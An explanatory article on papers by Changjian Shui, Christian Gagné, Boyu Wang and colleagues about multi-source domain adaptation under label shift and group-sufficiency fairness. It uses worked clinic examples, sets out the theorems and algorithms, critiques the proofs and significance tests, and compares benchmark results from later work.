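# Christian Gagné, Changjian Shui and Boyu Wang on distribution shift and fairness across subgroups

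## The researchers, distribution shift and three definitions of fairness

Christian Gagné, Changjian Shui and Boyu Wang are machine-learning researchers at Canadian universities. In 2021 and 2022, they and several co-authors published three conference papers about models that learn from more than one population. Such a model finds a statistical pattern that links inputs to an outcome, for example a patient's symptoms to whether the patient is ill. The pattern can differ between populations, and a model that averages over the differences may work poorly for some people.

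In *Aggregating From Multiple Target-Shifted Sources* (2021), Shui, Li and colleagues combine several training datasets to make predictions for a population that none of them matches. The other two papers concern fairness. In *Fair Representation Learning through Implicit Path Alignment* (2022), Shui, Chen and colleagues aim for a single predictor that is best for each of two subgroups. In *On Learning Fairness and Accuracy on Multiple Subgroups* (2022), Shui, Xu and colleagues study many subgroups with few examples in each.

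Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data on which people use it. It is linked to fairness across subgroups because a dataset from another country and a subgroup within one country both have, mathematically, probability distributions over inputs and outcomes that differ from those of other datasets or subgroups. Shui says on his web page that, from a technical perspective, problems of bias and discrimination are "inherently connected with distribution shift".

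### The authors and their shares in the work

Gagné has been a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Université Laval in Quebec City since 2008. According to his home page, he is the founding director of the university's Institute Intelligence and Data and works on the robustness and generalization of deep neural networks, with applications from microscopy to transport. He has also held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post, since 2019, according to *Christian Gagné*, a profile published by CIFAR, the charity that awards the chair.

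Shui did his doctorate at Laval from 2017 to March 2022, with a thesis on learning from limited labelled data by matching distributions. His curriculum vitae lists Gagné and Wang as his supervisors. After postdoctoral posts at McGill University and the Vector Institute in Toronto, he became an assistant professor at the University of Ottawa, where he works on fairness in machine learning and health care (uOttawa, *Changjian Shui*). Wang joined Western University in London, Ontario, in 2019 and is an associate professor of computer science there (Western University, *Boyu Wang*).

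Shui is first author of all three papers, sharing that position on the last with Gezheng Xu of Western University. The two papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) list Wang and Gagné as corresponding authors. Gagné's name comes last on both fairness papers, the place that usually goes to a senior researcher, but fourth of six on the 2021 paper, where Wang's comes last. Gagné can therefore be described as a senior co-author who supervised Shui's doctorate, but the author lists don't justify crediting him alone with a particular theorem or algorithm. The papers deal with error bounds and training methods, and are not statements of Gagné's views on the risks of AI.

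### Distribution shift in two clinics

Suppose a chest clinic records whether each patient has a persistent cough (the input, x) and whether the patient turns out to have pneumonia (the outcome or label, y). Of its 100 patients, 50 have pneumonia. Forty of those 50 (80%) cough, as do 10 of the 50 healthy patients (20%). A model trained on these records will learn that a coughing patient has an 80% chance of being ill.

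A second clinic wants to use the model. It also has 100 patients, but only 20 are ill. The first clinic is now a source, which provides labelled data to learn from, and the second is the target, the population to make predictions for. Coughs are as common as before among both the ill and the healthy, so 16 ill patients and 16 healthy ones cough. The disease and its symptoms are unchanged, but the chance that a coughing patient is ill has dropped to 50%, while the model still predicts 80%.

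Researchers call this label shift, or target shift. The classes, here ill and healthy, occur in different proportions in source and target, but the class-conditional distribution P(x|y), which describes how the inputs are spread within one class, stays the same. When only the proportions change, a simple correction is to weight each source patient by their class's share in the target divided by its share in the source. The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the ill and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the healthy. The 40 coughing ill patients then count as 16 and the 10 coughing healthy ones also count as 16, which gives the correct 50%.

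In real populations, P(x|y) usually differs as well. The second clinic, for example, may see people earlier in the disease, when fewer of them cough. In the 2021 paper, Shui and colleagues allow both differences at once. They give medical diagnosis as an example, since disease rates can vary drastically between countries. They also point out that the general problem has no solution without any labels from the target. Without diagnoses, the second clinic can observe only that 32 of its 100 patients cough. If 20% of healthy patients cough, this fits both 20 ill patients of whom 80% cough and 30 ill patients of whom 60% cough. A coughing patient's risk of being ill is 50% in the first case and 56% in the second. More unlabelled data can't distinguish the two cases, so the clinic needs either some labels or a further assumption.

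### From clinics to subgroups

Now suppose the two sets of 100 patients attend the same clinic and differ in a sensitive attribute such as race. The arithmetic is the same. The share of ill people in a subgroup is its base rate, and a difference in base rates between subgroups is label shift. But the goal is different, because every subgroup is now a target, whereas in the two-clinic problem the source data was only used to help the target's patients. Somebody therefore has to decide what it would mean for one model to treat all the subgroups fairly.

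Researchers have proposed dozens of answers. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, reduces them to essentially three. In the notation of the third paper, A is the subgroup, Y is the true outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), f(X) is the score between 0 and 1 that the model gives a person with inputs X, and E is an average.

Demographic parity requires the average score to be the same in every subgroup:

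E[f(X) | A] = E[f(X)]

If the model only outputs yes or no, this means it flags the same share of each subgroup as ill. The definition does not use the true outcome.

Equalized odds makes the same demand separately among people who are in fact ill and people who are in fact healthy:

E[f(X) | Y, A] = E[f(X) | Y]

For a yes-or-no model, the chance that an ill person is missed is then the same in every subgroup, and so is the chance that a healthy person gets a false alarm.

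Group sufficiency, the criterion of both fairness papers, turns the question round. It starts from the score and asks about the outcome:

E[Y | f(X), A] = E[Y | f(X)]

Sufficiency requires that people with the same score have the same expected outcome whatever their subgroup, so a doctor who knows a patient's score learns nothing more about the risk from the patient's race. Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used American health-risk algorithm did not satisfy this condition. The score need not be a true probability, so a score of 0.7 can correspond to a 40% risk, as long as it does so in every subgroup. If the score also equals the actual risk in each subgroup, it is calibrated by group. The textbook chapter shows that a sufficient score can be calibrated by group just by relabelling its values.

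Educational testers had similar fairness criteria in the 1960s, before these appeared in machine learning. T. Anne Cleary, for example, asked whether knowing a student's group improved a linear prediction of college grades from test scores.

### Why the definitions conflict

Consider three ways of deciding whom to flag in the same two groups of 100, where 50 and 20 people are ill. The first is a perfect predictor. The second ranks the people in each group by how likely they are to be ill, without error, and flags the top 35. The third flags everyone who coughs.

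| Rule | Group | People flagged | Ill, among flagged | Ill, among unflagged | Flagged, among ill | Flagged, among healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 50 ill | 50 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect predictor | 20 ill | 20 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Likeliest 35 | 50 ill | 35 | 100% | 23% | 70% | 0% |
| Likeliest 35 | 20 ill | 35 | 57% | 0% | 100% | 19% |
| Everyone who coughs | 50 ill | 50 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
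| Everyone who coughs | 20 ill | 32 | 50% | 6% | 80% | 20% |

The perfect predictor satisfies sufficiency, since in both groups everyone it flags is ill and everyone it doesn't flag is healthy. It violates demographic parity because it flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second. Flagging 35 people in each group restores parity but makes 30 of the 200 decisions wrong. In the first group, 15 ill people go unflagged. In the second, all 20 ill people are flagged, along with 15 healthy ones. Sufficiency no longer holds, because 100% of the people flagged in the first group are ill, compared with 57% in the second.

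No rule can avoid this conflict when the groups' base rates differ. A group's base rate is the risk at each score, averaged over the scores its members receive. Sufficiency makes the risk at each score the same in both groups, so if the scores are also distributed the same way in both groups, the base rates must be equal. The textbook chapter's only condition for the conflict is therefore that the outcome depends statistically on the group, which for an outcome like illness means that base rates differ.

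The chapter proves that result for full independence, meaning that the whole distribution of scores is the same in every group. In the third paper, Shui and colleagues state the same conflict but define parity by the average score alone, which makes their claim slightly too strong. Suppose half of the first group scores 1 and is ill, the other half scores 0 and is healthy, and everyone in the second group scores 0.5 and has a 20% risk. The average score is 0.5 in both groups, and the groups share no scores, so no score carries a different risk in each group. Both definitions therefore hold, although the base rates are 50% and 20%. This counterexample depends on a score of 0.5 corresponding to a risk of 20%. The conflict does hold for scores calibrated by group, because their average is the base rate, and for yes-or-no predictions, because equal averages mean equal distributions.

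The conflict with equalized odds needs a little more, because the perfect predictor satisfies both definitions. Flagging everyone who coughs shows what happens once a rule makes mistakes. It catches 80% of the ill and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy in each group, so equalized odds holds exactly. But a flag means an 80% risk in the first group and a 50% risk in the second. These are the figures from the two clinics, and the cause is the same. By Bayes' rule the share of flagged people who are ill is

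TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

where p is the group's base rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of ill people whom the rule flags, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of healthy people whom it flags. Equalized odds fixes TPR and FPR across groups. If p still varies, the result varies with it, unless one of the two rates is zero.

For yes-or-no predictions, sufficiency and equalized odds cannot both hold when base rates differ and the rule produces some false alarms. For graded scores, the chapter's condition is that every combination of group, score and outcome has a positive probability, so no score makes the outcome certain. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation (2022)*, a technical blog post, traces the result to 2016 work by Kleinberg and colleagues and gives only two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. Neither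 is common in medicine, lending or criminal justice.

### The case for sufficiency, and an objection

Someone therefore has to choose among the criteria. In a 2022 blog post, *Invariance and Learning Fair Representation*, Shui prefers sufficiency because the other two criteria inherently trade off against accuracy, even when the true distribution is known. The 30 wrong decisions support Shui's argument about demographic parity. The argument is less clear-cut for equalized odds, since a perfect predictor satisfies it without losing accuracy. Imperfect models do lose accuracy, because the best of them generally have different error rates in groups with different base rates. Defenders of equalized odds can reply, as *Classification* does, that error rates show who is harmed by a model's mistakes, and that these people may already be at a disadvantage.

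The same chapter points out that ordinary training often achieves sufficiency without a fairness constraint. The best possible score, the expected outcome given everything in the input, is automatically calibrated for any group that the input identifies. The chapter gives the example of a random forest, a standard off-the-shelf method, trained to predict income from American census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its training included no fairness term, yet its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. The chapter concludes that imposing sufficiency "may not be much of an intervention".

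This holds only if the model's inputs reveal which group a person belongs to. A model trained on all 200 patients with only the cough as input gives everyone who coughs the same score of 68%, because 56 of the 82 who cough are ill, but their true risk is 80% in one group and 50% in the other. Scarce data can cause similar errors even when the inputs include the group. Shui and colleagues argue that the reassuring theory may fail for models with very many parameters and few examples per subgroup, and their fairness methods are valuable mostly in such cases.

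## 2021: combining datasets whose label proportions differ from the target's

Multi-source domain adaptation trains a model for one target dataset using several source datasets that each differ from it. Before 2021, the usual rule was to give more weight to sources whose inputs looked like the target's, which was attractive because comparing inputs takes no target labels. Under the theory behind this rule, the target error is at most the sum of three quantities: the error on the sources, the distance between source and target inputs, and the lowest error that any single model could reach on all the datasets at once. Nobody can measure the third without target labels, so researchers generally assumed that it was small.

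Shui and colleagues give a counterexample. Two sources have exactly the same inputs as the target, but one of them has a different boundary between the classes. In terms of clinics, suppose half of the patients cough at clinic A, clinic B and the target clinic. At A and the target, the coughing patients are the ill ones. Clinic B records a different disease, and its ill patients are the ones who don't cough. Judged by their inputs alone, A and B look equally good, yet a model trained on B gets every target patient wrong.

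The rule can also reject a good source. In the earlier two-clinic example, coughs were more common in the source than in the target only because illness was more common there too.

The authors had used the rule themselves, in a 2019 paper on task similarity by Shui, Gagné, Wang and two co-authors, which they list among the methods that compare inputs. In 2020 Shui and others studied another measure of distribution shift, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In the 2021 paper the authors compare P(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, and measure the difference by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. They prefer it because it is theoretically tighter than the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

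### A limit on the target error

Theorem 1 concerns R_T(h), the expected loss of a predictor h on the target. With probability at least 1 − 4δ,

R_T(h) ≤ Σ w_t R̂_t(h) + B(w) + LK Σ w_t D_t + L_max · max ‖α_t − α̂_t‖ + Comp

The sums run over the sources t. The source weights w_t, which the paper writes as λ, are non-negative and sum to one.

The proof bounds the error one class at a time. If similar inputs always have similar losses, a model's error on the target's ill patients exceeds its error on a source's ill patients by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. Averaging over the classes, weighted by the target's proportions, then gives the core of the bound.

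R̂_t(h) is the average loss on source t after each example's loss is multiplied by the estimated label ratio α̂_t. This ratio is the class weight from the two-clinic example, the target share divided by the source share. D_t is the Wasserstein distance between source and target within each class, averaged over the target's classes. The constants L and K limit how fast the loss and the prediction can change. A source should therefore get a high weight if the model fits it well and its classes look like the target's, even if its class proportions are very different.

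B(w) penalizes putting all the weight on one source, since relying on one small dataset makes the estimated error noisier. It is proportional to √(Σ w_t²/β_t), where β_t is source t's share of all the source examples, so it is smallest when each source's weight equals its share. B(w) also grows with the largest label ratio, so the guarantee weakens if a class is common in the target but rare in a source.

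The fourth term is the error in the estimated label ratios, multiplied by the largest possible loss, L_max. Comp covers the remaining sampling error and shrinks as the datasets grow.

The proof assumes that w is fixed in advance, but the algorithm chooses w from the same data. A strict guarantee for the chosen weights would need a further argument, so Theorem 1 is better read as motivation for the selection rule.

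Theorem 2 replaces the raw inputs with features computed by a learned function φ, called a representation, and leaves out the sampling terms. The distances between raw inputs are fixed, but a neural network can adjust its features until each class's source features lie close to its target features.

### How the algorithm works

The Wasserstein Aggregation Domain Network (WADN) holds α̂ and w fixed while training the network during each pass through the data. After each pass, it re-estimates them and blends the new values with the old ones to keep training stable.

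Training starts from the reweighted loss. Suppose a source has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative product reviews, and half of the negative ones are dropped. Positive reviews then make up two thirds of the source, while the target is still balanced. The label ratios, which divide each label's target proportion by its source proportion, are 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for positive reviews and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for negative ones. With these weights, the 1,000 positive reviews count as 750 reviews, and so do the 500 negative ones.

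WADN also has to bring the features of each class together across datasets. Doing this exactly would mean solving a separate transport problem for every source and class, or 195 problems with three sources and 65 classes. Shui and colleagues judge this impractical, so they combine two approximations, weighted equally.

For one of these, the algorithm averages the features of each class in the source and in the target, and penalizes the distance between the two averages. This distance equals the Wasserstein distance if the features of a class form Gaussian clouds of the same shape in both. The algorithm ignores differences in shape because a training batch of 20 to 128 examples has too few members of each class to estimate them.

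The other approximation uses critics, small networks trained against the main one. The critic for a source learns to give that source's reweighted features higher scores than the target's features, and the main network learns features that shrink the gap. Lemma 1 equates the largest possible gap with the class-by-class distance, but the proof moves a maximum outside a sum over classes, which is valid only if one critic is the best for every class. Otherwise the gap is smaller. It can be zero when the classes are swapped, as they are between clinic B and the target in the counterexample, where all the label ratios are 1. Comparing class means would reveal that swap if the target had labels, but it can also underestimate the true distance, because two distributions with the same mean can have different shapes. So the quantity that WADN minimizes is not itself an upper limit on the target error.

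Finally, the algorithm chooses w by solving a convex problem, one with no false minima in which a solver could get stuck. Each source has a cost, its reweighted loss plus C0 times its class-by-class distance, and WADN minimizes

Σ w_t · cost_t + C1 √(Σ w_t²/β_t)

Suppose sources A and B are the same size and have costs of 0.3 and 0.5. With C1 = 0, A gets all the weight. With C1 = 0.5, A gets about 0.60 and B about 0.40. With C1 = 1, the value Shui and colleagues use for product reviews, the weights are about 0.55 and 0.45, so at costs like these the rule gives the better source only slightly more weight.

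### When the target has no labels

With some target labels, the label ratios come from counting. Without them, WADN uses the classifier's predictions on the source and the target. The confusion matrix C[y,k] records the share of source examples that belong to class k and that the classifier assigns to class y. The algorithm looks for ratios that make the reweighted matrix reproduce the predictions on the target:

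Σ_k C[y,k] α̂(k) ≈ the share of target examples that the classifier assigns to y

In the two-clinic example, let the classifier call everyone who coughs ill. Of the source's 100 patients, 40 are ill and cough, 10 are healthy and cough, 10 are ill and don't cough, and 40 are healthy and don't cough. In the target, 32% cough. The equations are

0.4 α(ill) + 0.1 α(healthy) = 0.32
0.1 α(ill) + 0.4 α(healthy) = 0.68

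and their solution is 0.4 and 1.6, the correct ratios, although no target patient has a diagnosis.

The calculation assumes that ill people cough as often in the target as in the source, and that the same is true of healthy people. In the other case that fits the 32%, 30 patients are ill and 60% of them cough. The equations still give ratios of 0.4 and 1.6, but the true ratios are 0.6 and 1.4.

Shui and colleagues therefore add generalized label shift, an assumption that Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2020. Under this assumption, some representation of the input has the same distribution in source and target once the label is given. Coughs may differ between the clinics, but perhaps a combination of blood tests and X-rays looks the same in ill patients at both. With those features, only the label proportions differ, so the confusion matrix measured on the source also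 applies to the target.

The assumption is weaker than requiring the raw inputs of each class to match, which fails for, say, handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. But it only requires that suitable features exist. A representation that maps every patient to the same value would satisfy it and still be useless, so the features must also separate the classes. One sufficient condition is that the features form one cluster per class. WADN has to find such features while estimating the target's class means from its own predicted labels, so early mistakes can distort both the means and the label ratios. The authors acknowledge that training may not reach the best solution.

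They use the same method when some source classes are missing from the target. The correct ratio for a missing class is zero, so they add a penalty on the sum of the ratios to encourage zeros. When a source's classes are equally common, this penalty has no effect because the other constraints already fix the sum, so any zeros must come from matching the predictions.

### The experiments

Shui and colleagues tested WADN on three collections of four datasets each, using each dataset in turn as the target and the other three as sources. The Amazon collection contains positive and negative reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. The digits collection has two sets of handwritten digits, one of house numbers and one of synthetic images. Office-Home shows 65 kinds of object in artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. They created label shift in the first two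 collections by dropping half of the negative reviews from the Amazon sources and half of the digits 5 to 9 from the digits sources, leaving the targets unchanged. In Office-Home, the label proportions differ naturally.

| Labels and classes in the target | Data | WADN | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | Amazon reviews | 80.43% | 74.99% (MDMN) |
| No labels | Digits | 83.22% | 81.00% (MDMN) |
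| No labels | Office-Home | 79.39% | 76.54% (DARN) |
| 10% of examples labelled | Amazon reviews | 78.91% | 76.06% (no adaptation) |
| 10% of examples labelled | Digits | 82.75% | 81.08% (RLUS) |
| No labels, 35 of 65 classes | Office-Home | 83.98% | 78.28% (PADA) |

MDMN and DARN weight sources by their inputs. RLUS compares sources using the labelled target examples. PADA handles missing classes but treats all the sources as a single source.

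The Amazon results support the argument against matching inputs. Without target labels, DANN, a standard method that makes source and target features indistinguishable, reached 72.00% on the merged sources, while a model trained with no adaptation reached 73.81%. With 10% of the target labelled, all seven adaptation methods compared with WADN did worse than a model trained on the sources and the labelled target examples together. WADN was less accurate on reviews with those labels than without any, but it had about 200 labelled target reviews in the first case and 2,000 unlabelled ones in the second.

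The learned source weights also look sensible. When the target was house numbers, WADN gave most weight to the synthetic digits and little to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. This case was easy, since the synthetic images are transformed house numbers.

The evidence that WADN selects sources better is weaker. In two of the three collections, the authors introduced the shift that WADN corrects, and most of the competing methods could not correct it. When almost no reviews were dropped, DARN led by less than one point. Office-Home is the fairer test, and WADN led there by 2.85 points without target labels. But the paper does not compare WADN with the earlier multi-source method for label shift by Redko and colleagues, which it cites. Its further experiments vary the amount of shift, the number of labels and the number of classes, but none removes a part of WADN. Testing a version with equal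 source weights, for example, would have shown how much of the gain comes from selecting sources and how much from correcting the label ratios.

The significance tests are also unclear. The authors put the best results in bold based on a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods by their paired differences, at the 0.05 level. Most results are averages of five runs. With five pairs, the smallest exact p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, even if WADN wins every time. A normal approximation without the usual continuity correction gives 0.043, which could explain the bold type, but it is unreliable for so few pairs. The authors may also have pooled runs from several targets. They don't explain how they formed the pairs in the paper or its appendix. The problem does not affect the experiment with missing classes, which had 15 runs. It also matters little where the gap is many times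 the variation between runs, as on DVD reviews, where WADN scored 79.64% and the best rival 69.64%, with standard deviations below one point.

### Later comparisons and criticism

The closest follow-up, Chen and Marchand's *Algorithm-Dependent Bounds for Representation Learning of Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2023), came from the same university and used the label-shifted Amazon and digits data as a benchmark. They list WADN without target labels at 79.34% on reviews and 83.21% on digits. These figures differ slightly from those of 2021, which suggests that they ran it again. WADN's results on reviews varied 2.5 to 5 times as much between runs as in the original paper, but it still led MDMN by more than four points.

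Chen and Marchand make three criticisms. The theorems assume labelled target examples and give no formal justification for using predicted labels instead. The estimated label ratios may be inaccurate. WADN also needs one critic per source and one feature mean for every class in every source, which requires a lot of computation when there are many sources.

Their alternative, IMDA, jointly aligns inputs and labels between the target and a weighted mixture of all the sources, so it needs neither explicit ratios nor separate critics. It scored 79.68% on reviews and 83.02% on digits, about the same as WADN. They also prove error bounds that depend on how much information the trained parameters contain about the data, but for targets without labels, these bounds include two quantities that must be assumed small. One is the lowest joint error from the older theory. The criticism of the missing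 theory is correct, but their own result still depends on an untestable assumption, though a different one.

Later Office-Home figures are not comparable with WADN's original 79.39%. In *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2023) gave WADN the same pretrained network as its competitors and obtained 76.1%. Most of the drop was on clip art, from 70.2% to 61.0%. The model without adaptation scored 68.8%, almost ten points more than in 2021, so WADN's advantage over it shrank from 20 points to 7. The network's type does not explain the change, because both papers describe a ResNet-50, a standard image network.

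Li and colleagues' own method, SIG, reached 77.8%. Like WADN, it estimates the target's class proportions from predictions and aligns class means, but it gives less influence to classes that are rare in the target or whose predicted labels are uncertain. On ImageCLEF, another image collection, WADN reached 88.9%, less than both SIG and an older method, MFSAN.

Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, posted online in April 2026, again list WADN at 76.1%, ahead of several methods published in 2023. Their method scores roughly 77%, about one point better than iMSDA, the strongest competitor in their table. In these comparisons, methods developed over four years improved on WADN by less than two points.

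No one without ties to the authors appears to have replicated the WADN results. Zijian Li, the second author of the WADN paper, was also the first author of the SIG paper and a co-author of Ng's. Ng and colleagues' figures for WADN match those in the SIG paper exactly, so they probably don't come from a new run. Qi Chen was also a co-author of Shui's first fairness paper.

In newer theoretical work, Ng and colleagues address the same difficulty as WADN differently. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and labels fit an unlabelled target, so they assume that a few hidden factors generate the data and vary enough across a large number of sources. They prove that the target's labels can be recovered under these conditions, which generalized label shift alone does not guarantee.

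The benchmarks hardly test these conditions. Kong and colleagues, who introduced iMSDA in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2023), need 2n + 1 sufficiently different datasets to recover n changing factors. They set n to 4 for Office-Home, which would require nine datasets, but Office-Home has only four. Their method still scored 76.19% there, and it scored 75.77% when they removed the part of the training objective that models the hidden factors.

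## May 2022: fairness as one best predictor for every subgroup

The 2021 method is meant to find features that have the same distribution in every dataset once the class is known. In a May 2022 paper, Shui and colleagues instead let the features be distributed differently in two subgroups, but require the best predictor built on them to be the same for both. People with the same score then have the same expected outcome in either subgroup, a property called group sufficiency.

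Their motivating case is the American health-risk algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. Health systems used its scores to choose patients for extra care, and Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Training for sufficiency would not necessarily have solved this problem, because the algorithm predicted health-care costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones. A fairness method can correct such a gap only if the outcome in its training data measures illness.

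In the clinic example, a representation that contains only the cough fails this test, because a cough indicates a different risk in each group. A representation that contains no inputs also fails, because the best constant score for each group is its base rate, which differs between groups. A representation that contains both the cough and the group passes, because one rule can then predict the right risk for coughing patients in each group. Sufficiency may therefore require a model to keep information about the group, which many other fair-representation methods try to remove.

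### The link to invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues had proposed the same condition for datasets in 2019. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), trains on data from several environments, such as hospitals, to find a representation on which one predictor is best in all of them. They hoped that a relationship that holds in every training environment would also hold in a new one. Predicting well in a new environment, called domain generalization, is harder than domain adaptation because no data from that environment is available during training.

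Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel connected this work to fairness in 2020 by treating population groups as domains. Arif Khan (2020), in *Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and Domain Generalization (Research Summary)*, describes their algorithm, which searches for the division of the training data that is worst for an existing model, then trains for invariance across the parts. They used it on the Adult income dataset to pursue group sufficiency without access to the sensitive groups. But it found useful divisions only when the existing model relied on misleading features.

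In *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (2021), Shui, Wang and Gagné had also studied how to regularize the representations that domain generalization methods learn. In the fairness paper, they cite this work and a paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues as evidence that IRM v1, the practical version of IRM, does not necessarily find the true invariance. IRM v1 penalizes the slope of each group's loss with respect to a shared predictor. This slope is zero when the predictor is already the best one for that group. In *Invariance and Learning Fair Representation*, Shui attributes IRM v1's failures to optimization difficulties. The 2022 method aims at the same condition in a different way, but the authors do not claim that it generalizes to unseen populations, because two subgroups are too few to guarantee that.

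### The two-level problem

Let φ be the representation, h a predictor that turns features into a score, and L₀ and L₁ the average losses on the two subgroups. Shui and colleagues want to solve

min over φ: L₀(h₀\*, φ) + L₁(h₁\*, φ), subject to h₀\* = h₁\*

where h₀\* minimizes L₀(h, φ) and h₁\* minimizes L₁(h, φ)

This is bilevel optimization, because the outer choice of φ depends on the solutions of the two inner problems.

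Proposition 3.1 connects the problem to sufficiency. With squared loss, the best score for people with features z is their average outcome, E[Y | Z = z]. With logistic loss, it is the log-odds of a positive outcome, which determines the same average. If the two best predictors are one function h\*, then

E₀[Y | Z = z] = E₁[Y | Z = z]

and therefore

E₀[Y | h\*(Z) = t] = E₁[Y | h\*(Z) = t]

The second line follows because everyone with score t has the same average outcome, whatever features produced the score. With squared loss, that average is t, so an exact solution would also be calibrated by group, which is more than the authors set out to prove.

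The proof assumes that h can be any function and that training finds the exact minimum, but h is linear in three of the four experiments. Two groups can have the same best linear predictor even though their average outcomes follow different curves, so the proposition does not guarantee sufficiency for the trained models.

### How the algorithm works

Instead of imposing exact equality, the algorithm adds a penalty to the outer objective:

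L₀(h₀\*, φ) + L₁(h₁\*, φ) + (κ/2) ‖h₀\* − h₁\*‖²

The number κ sets how strongly fairness counts. For each batch of examples, the algorithm holds φ fixed and fits one predictor per subgroup. It then adjusts φ to reduce the penalized sum.

To make that adjustment, it has to know how the best predictors would change if φ changed. One option is to store every step of the predictors' training and differentiate back through all of them, which takes a lot of memory and time. Shui and colleagues use implicit differentiation instead. At the best predictor, the slope of the loss is zero:

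∇ₕL₀(h₀\*, φ) = 0

If φ moves slightly, h₀\* has to move as well to keep the slope at zero. Differentiating this equation gives

dh₀\*/dφ = −(∇ₕ²L₀)⁻¹ ∇φ∇ₕL₀

Here ∇ₕ²L₀ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature. Suppose the outcome is always twice the input, the representation multiplies the input by φ, and the predictor multiplies the result by h. The best h is then 2/φ. At φ = 1, with squared loss and inputs whose average square is 1, the Hessian is 2 and the mixed derivative is 4, so the formula gives −4/2 = −2. Raising φ by 0.01 should therefore lower the best h from 2 to about 1.98, which matches 2/1.01. The calculation uses only the final predictor, not the steps that led to it.

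Inverting the Hessian takes a lot of computation when a predictor has many parameters. The algorithm instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves the corresponding linear equations by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, without building the whole matrix. In a timing test on face images, the time needed to differentiate through every step grew in proportion to the number of steps, while the time for the implicit method barely changed.

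The method has two sources of error. The fitted predictors may be up to ε away from the best ones, and the solutions of the linear equations may be off by up to δ. Theorem 4.1 states that the error in the gradient for φ is then

O(κε + ε + δ)

provided that the losses are smooth, φ and h are bounded, and the Hessians are invertible. The first term arises because the gradient of the penalty contains κ(h₀ − h₁). An error of ε in each predictor can change this by 2κε, so a stronger fairness penalty magnifies any inaccuracy in the fit. With ε = 0.01, raising κ from 0.1 to 10 increases κε from 0.001 to 0.1.

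Shui and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between fairness and an accurate gradient. It applies when the tolerances are fixed, and fitting the predictors more precisely would ease it. In the three experiments where they report κ, they generally set it to 0.1 or less, so the fairness term added little error there unless the constants hidden by the O notation are large.

The theorem also does not establish whether training converges. An appendix offers a proof for the case where the errors shrink fast enough, but it shows only that successive changes in φ tend to zero. That does not guarantee convergence, because φ could keep drifting in ever smaller steps. The authors say convergence is uncertain for complex networks, though they observed the gradient falling towards zero on one dataset.

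### How the paper measures unfairness

For yes-or-no predictions Ŷ, the sufficiency gap is

½ Σ_y |P₀(Y = y | Ŷ = y) − P₁(Y = y | Ŷ = y)|

The gap is the average of two differences between the subgroups, one in how often a positive prediction is right and the other in how often a negative prediction is right. In the clinic example, flagging everyone who coughs is right for 80% of flagged patients in one group and 50% in the other. Not flagging the remaining patients is right for 80% and 94% of them, respectively. The gap is therefore (0.30 + 0.14)/2 = 0.22.

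For numerical outcomes, few people share exactly the same score, so the paper compares cumulative shares:

∫ |P₀(Y ≤ t | Ŷ ≤ t) − P₁(Y ≤ t | Ŷ ≤ t)| dt

In practice, the authors average the difference over 33 values of t. This average can be large even when sufficiency holds. Suppose that in both groups, people with a score of 1 are equally likely to have an outcome of 0 or 2, and people with a score of 3 are equally likely to have an outcome of 2 or 4. In one group 90% of people score 1 and the rest score 3, while in the other 90% score 3 and the rest score 1. At t = 3, the shares are 95% and 55%, although people with equal scores have the same distribution of outcomes in both groups. A lower regression gap is therefore only indirect evidence of greater sufficiency.

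### Results on four datasets

Two of the four tasks are classification. In one, the model identifies toxic online comments, and the subgroups are comments labelled with a Black or an Asian identity. The other uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The model predicts whether annotators called a face attractive, and the subgroups are men and women. In the two regression tasks, the model predicts the grades of white and non-white law students and the incomes of men and women in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth (NLSY).

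Shui and colleagues compare their method with ordinary training (ERM) and with two methods that aim at demographic parity. Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second model trained to detect the subgroup, and Fair Mixup trains on blends of examples from both subgroups. They also compare it with IRM v1 and one-step alignment, which are closer to their own method. One-step alignment starts both subgroups from the same predictor and penalizes the difference between their first training steps.

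Each cell gives accuracy or squared error first, then the sufficiency gap, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Toxic comments (accuracy / gap) | CelebA (accuracy / gap) | Law grades (error / gap) | NLSY incomes (error / gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.768 / 0.173 | 0.780 / 0.210 | 0.190 / 0.160 | 1.939 / 0.246 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.760 / 0.291 | 0.785 / 0.165 | 0.223 / 0.188 | 1.982 / 0.252 |
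| Fair Mixup | 0.758 / 0.343 | 0.792 / 0.160 | 0.216 / 0.172 | 1.979 / 0.246 |
| IRM v1 | 0.753 / 0.057 | 0.795 / 0.086 | 0.208 / 0.096 | 1.927 / 0.077 |
| One-step alignment | 0.755 / 0.048 | 0.797 / 0.086 | 0.204 / 0.125 | 1.904 / 0.090 |
| Implicit alignment | 0.760 / 0.051 | 0.794 / 0.074 | 0.198 / 0.091 | 1.906 / 0.051 |

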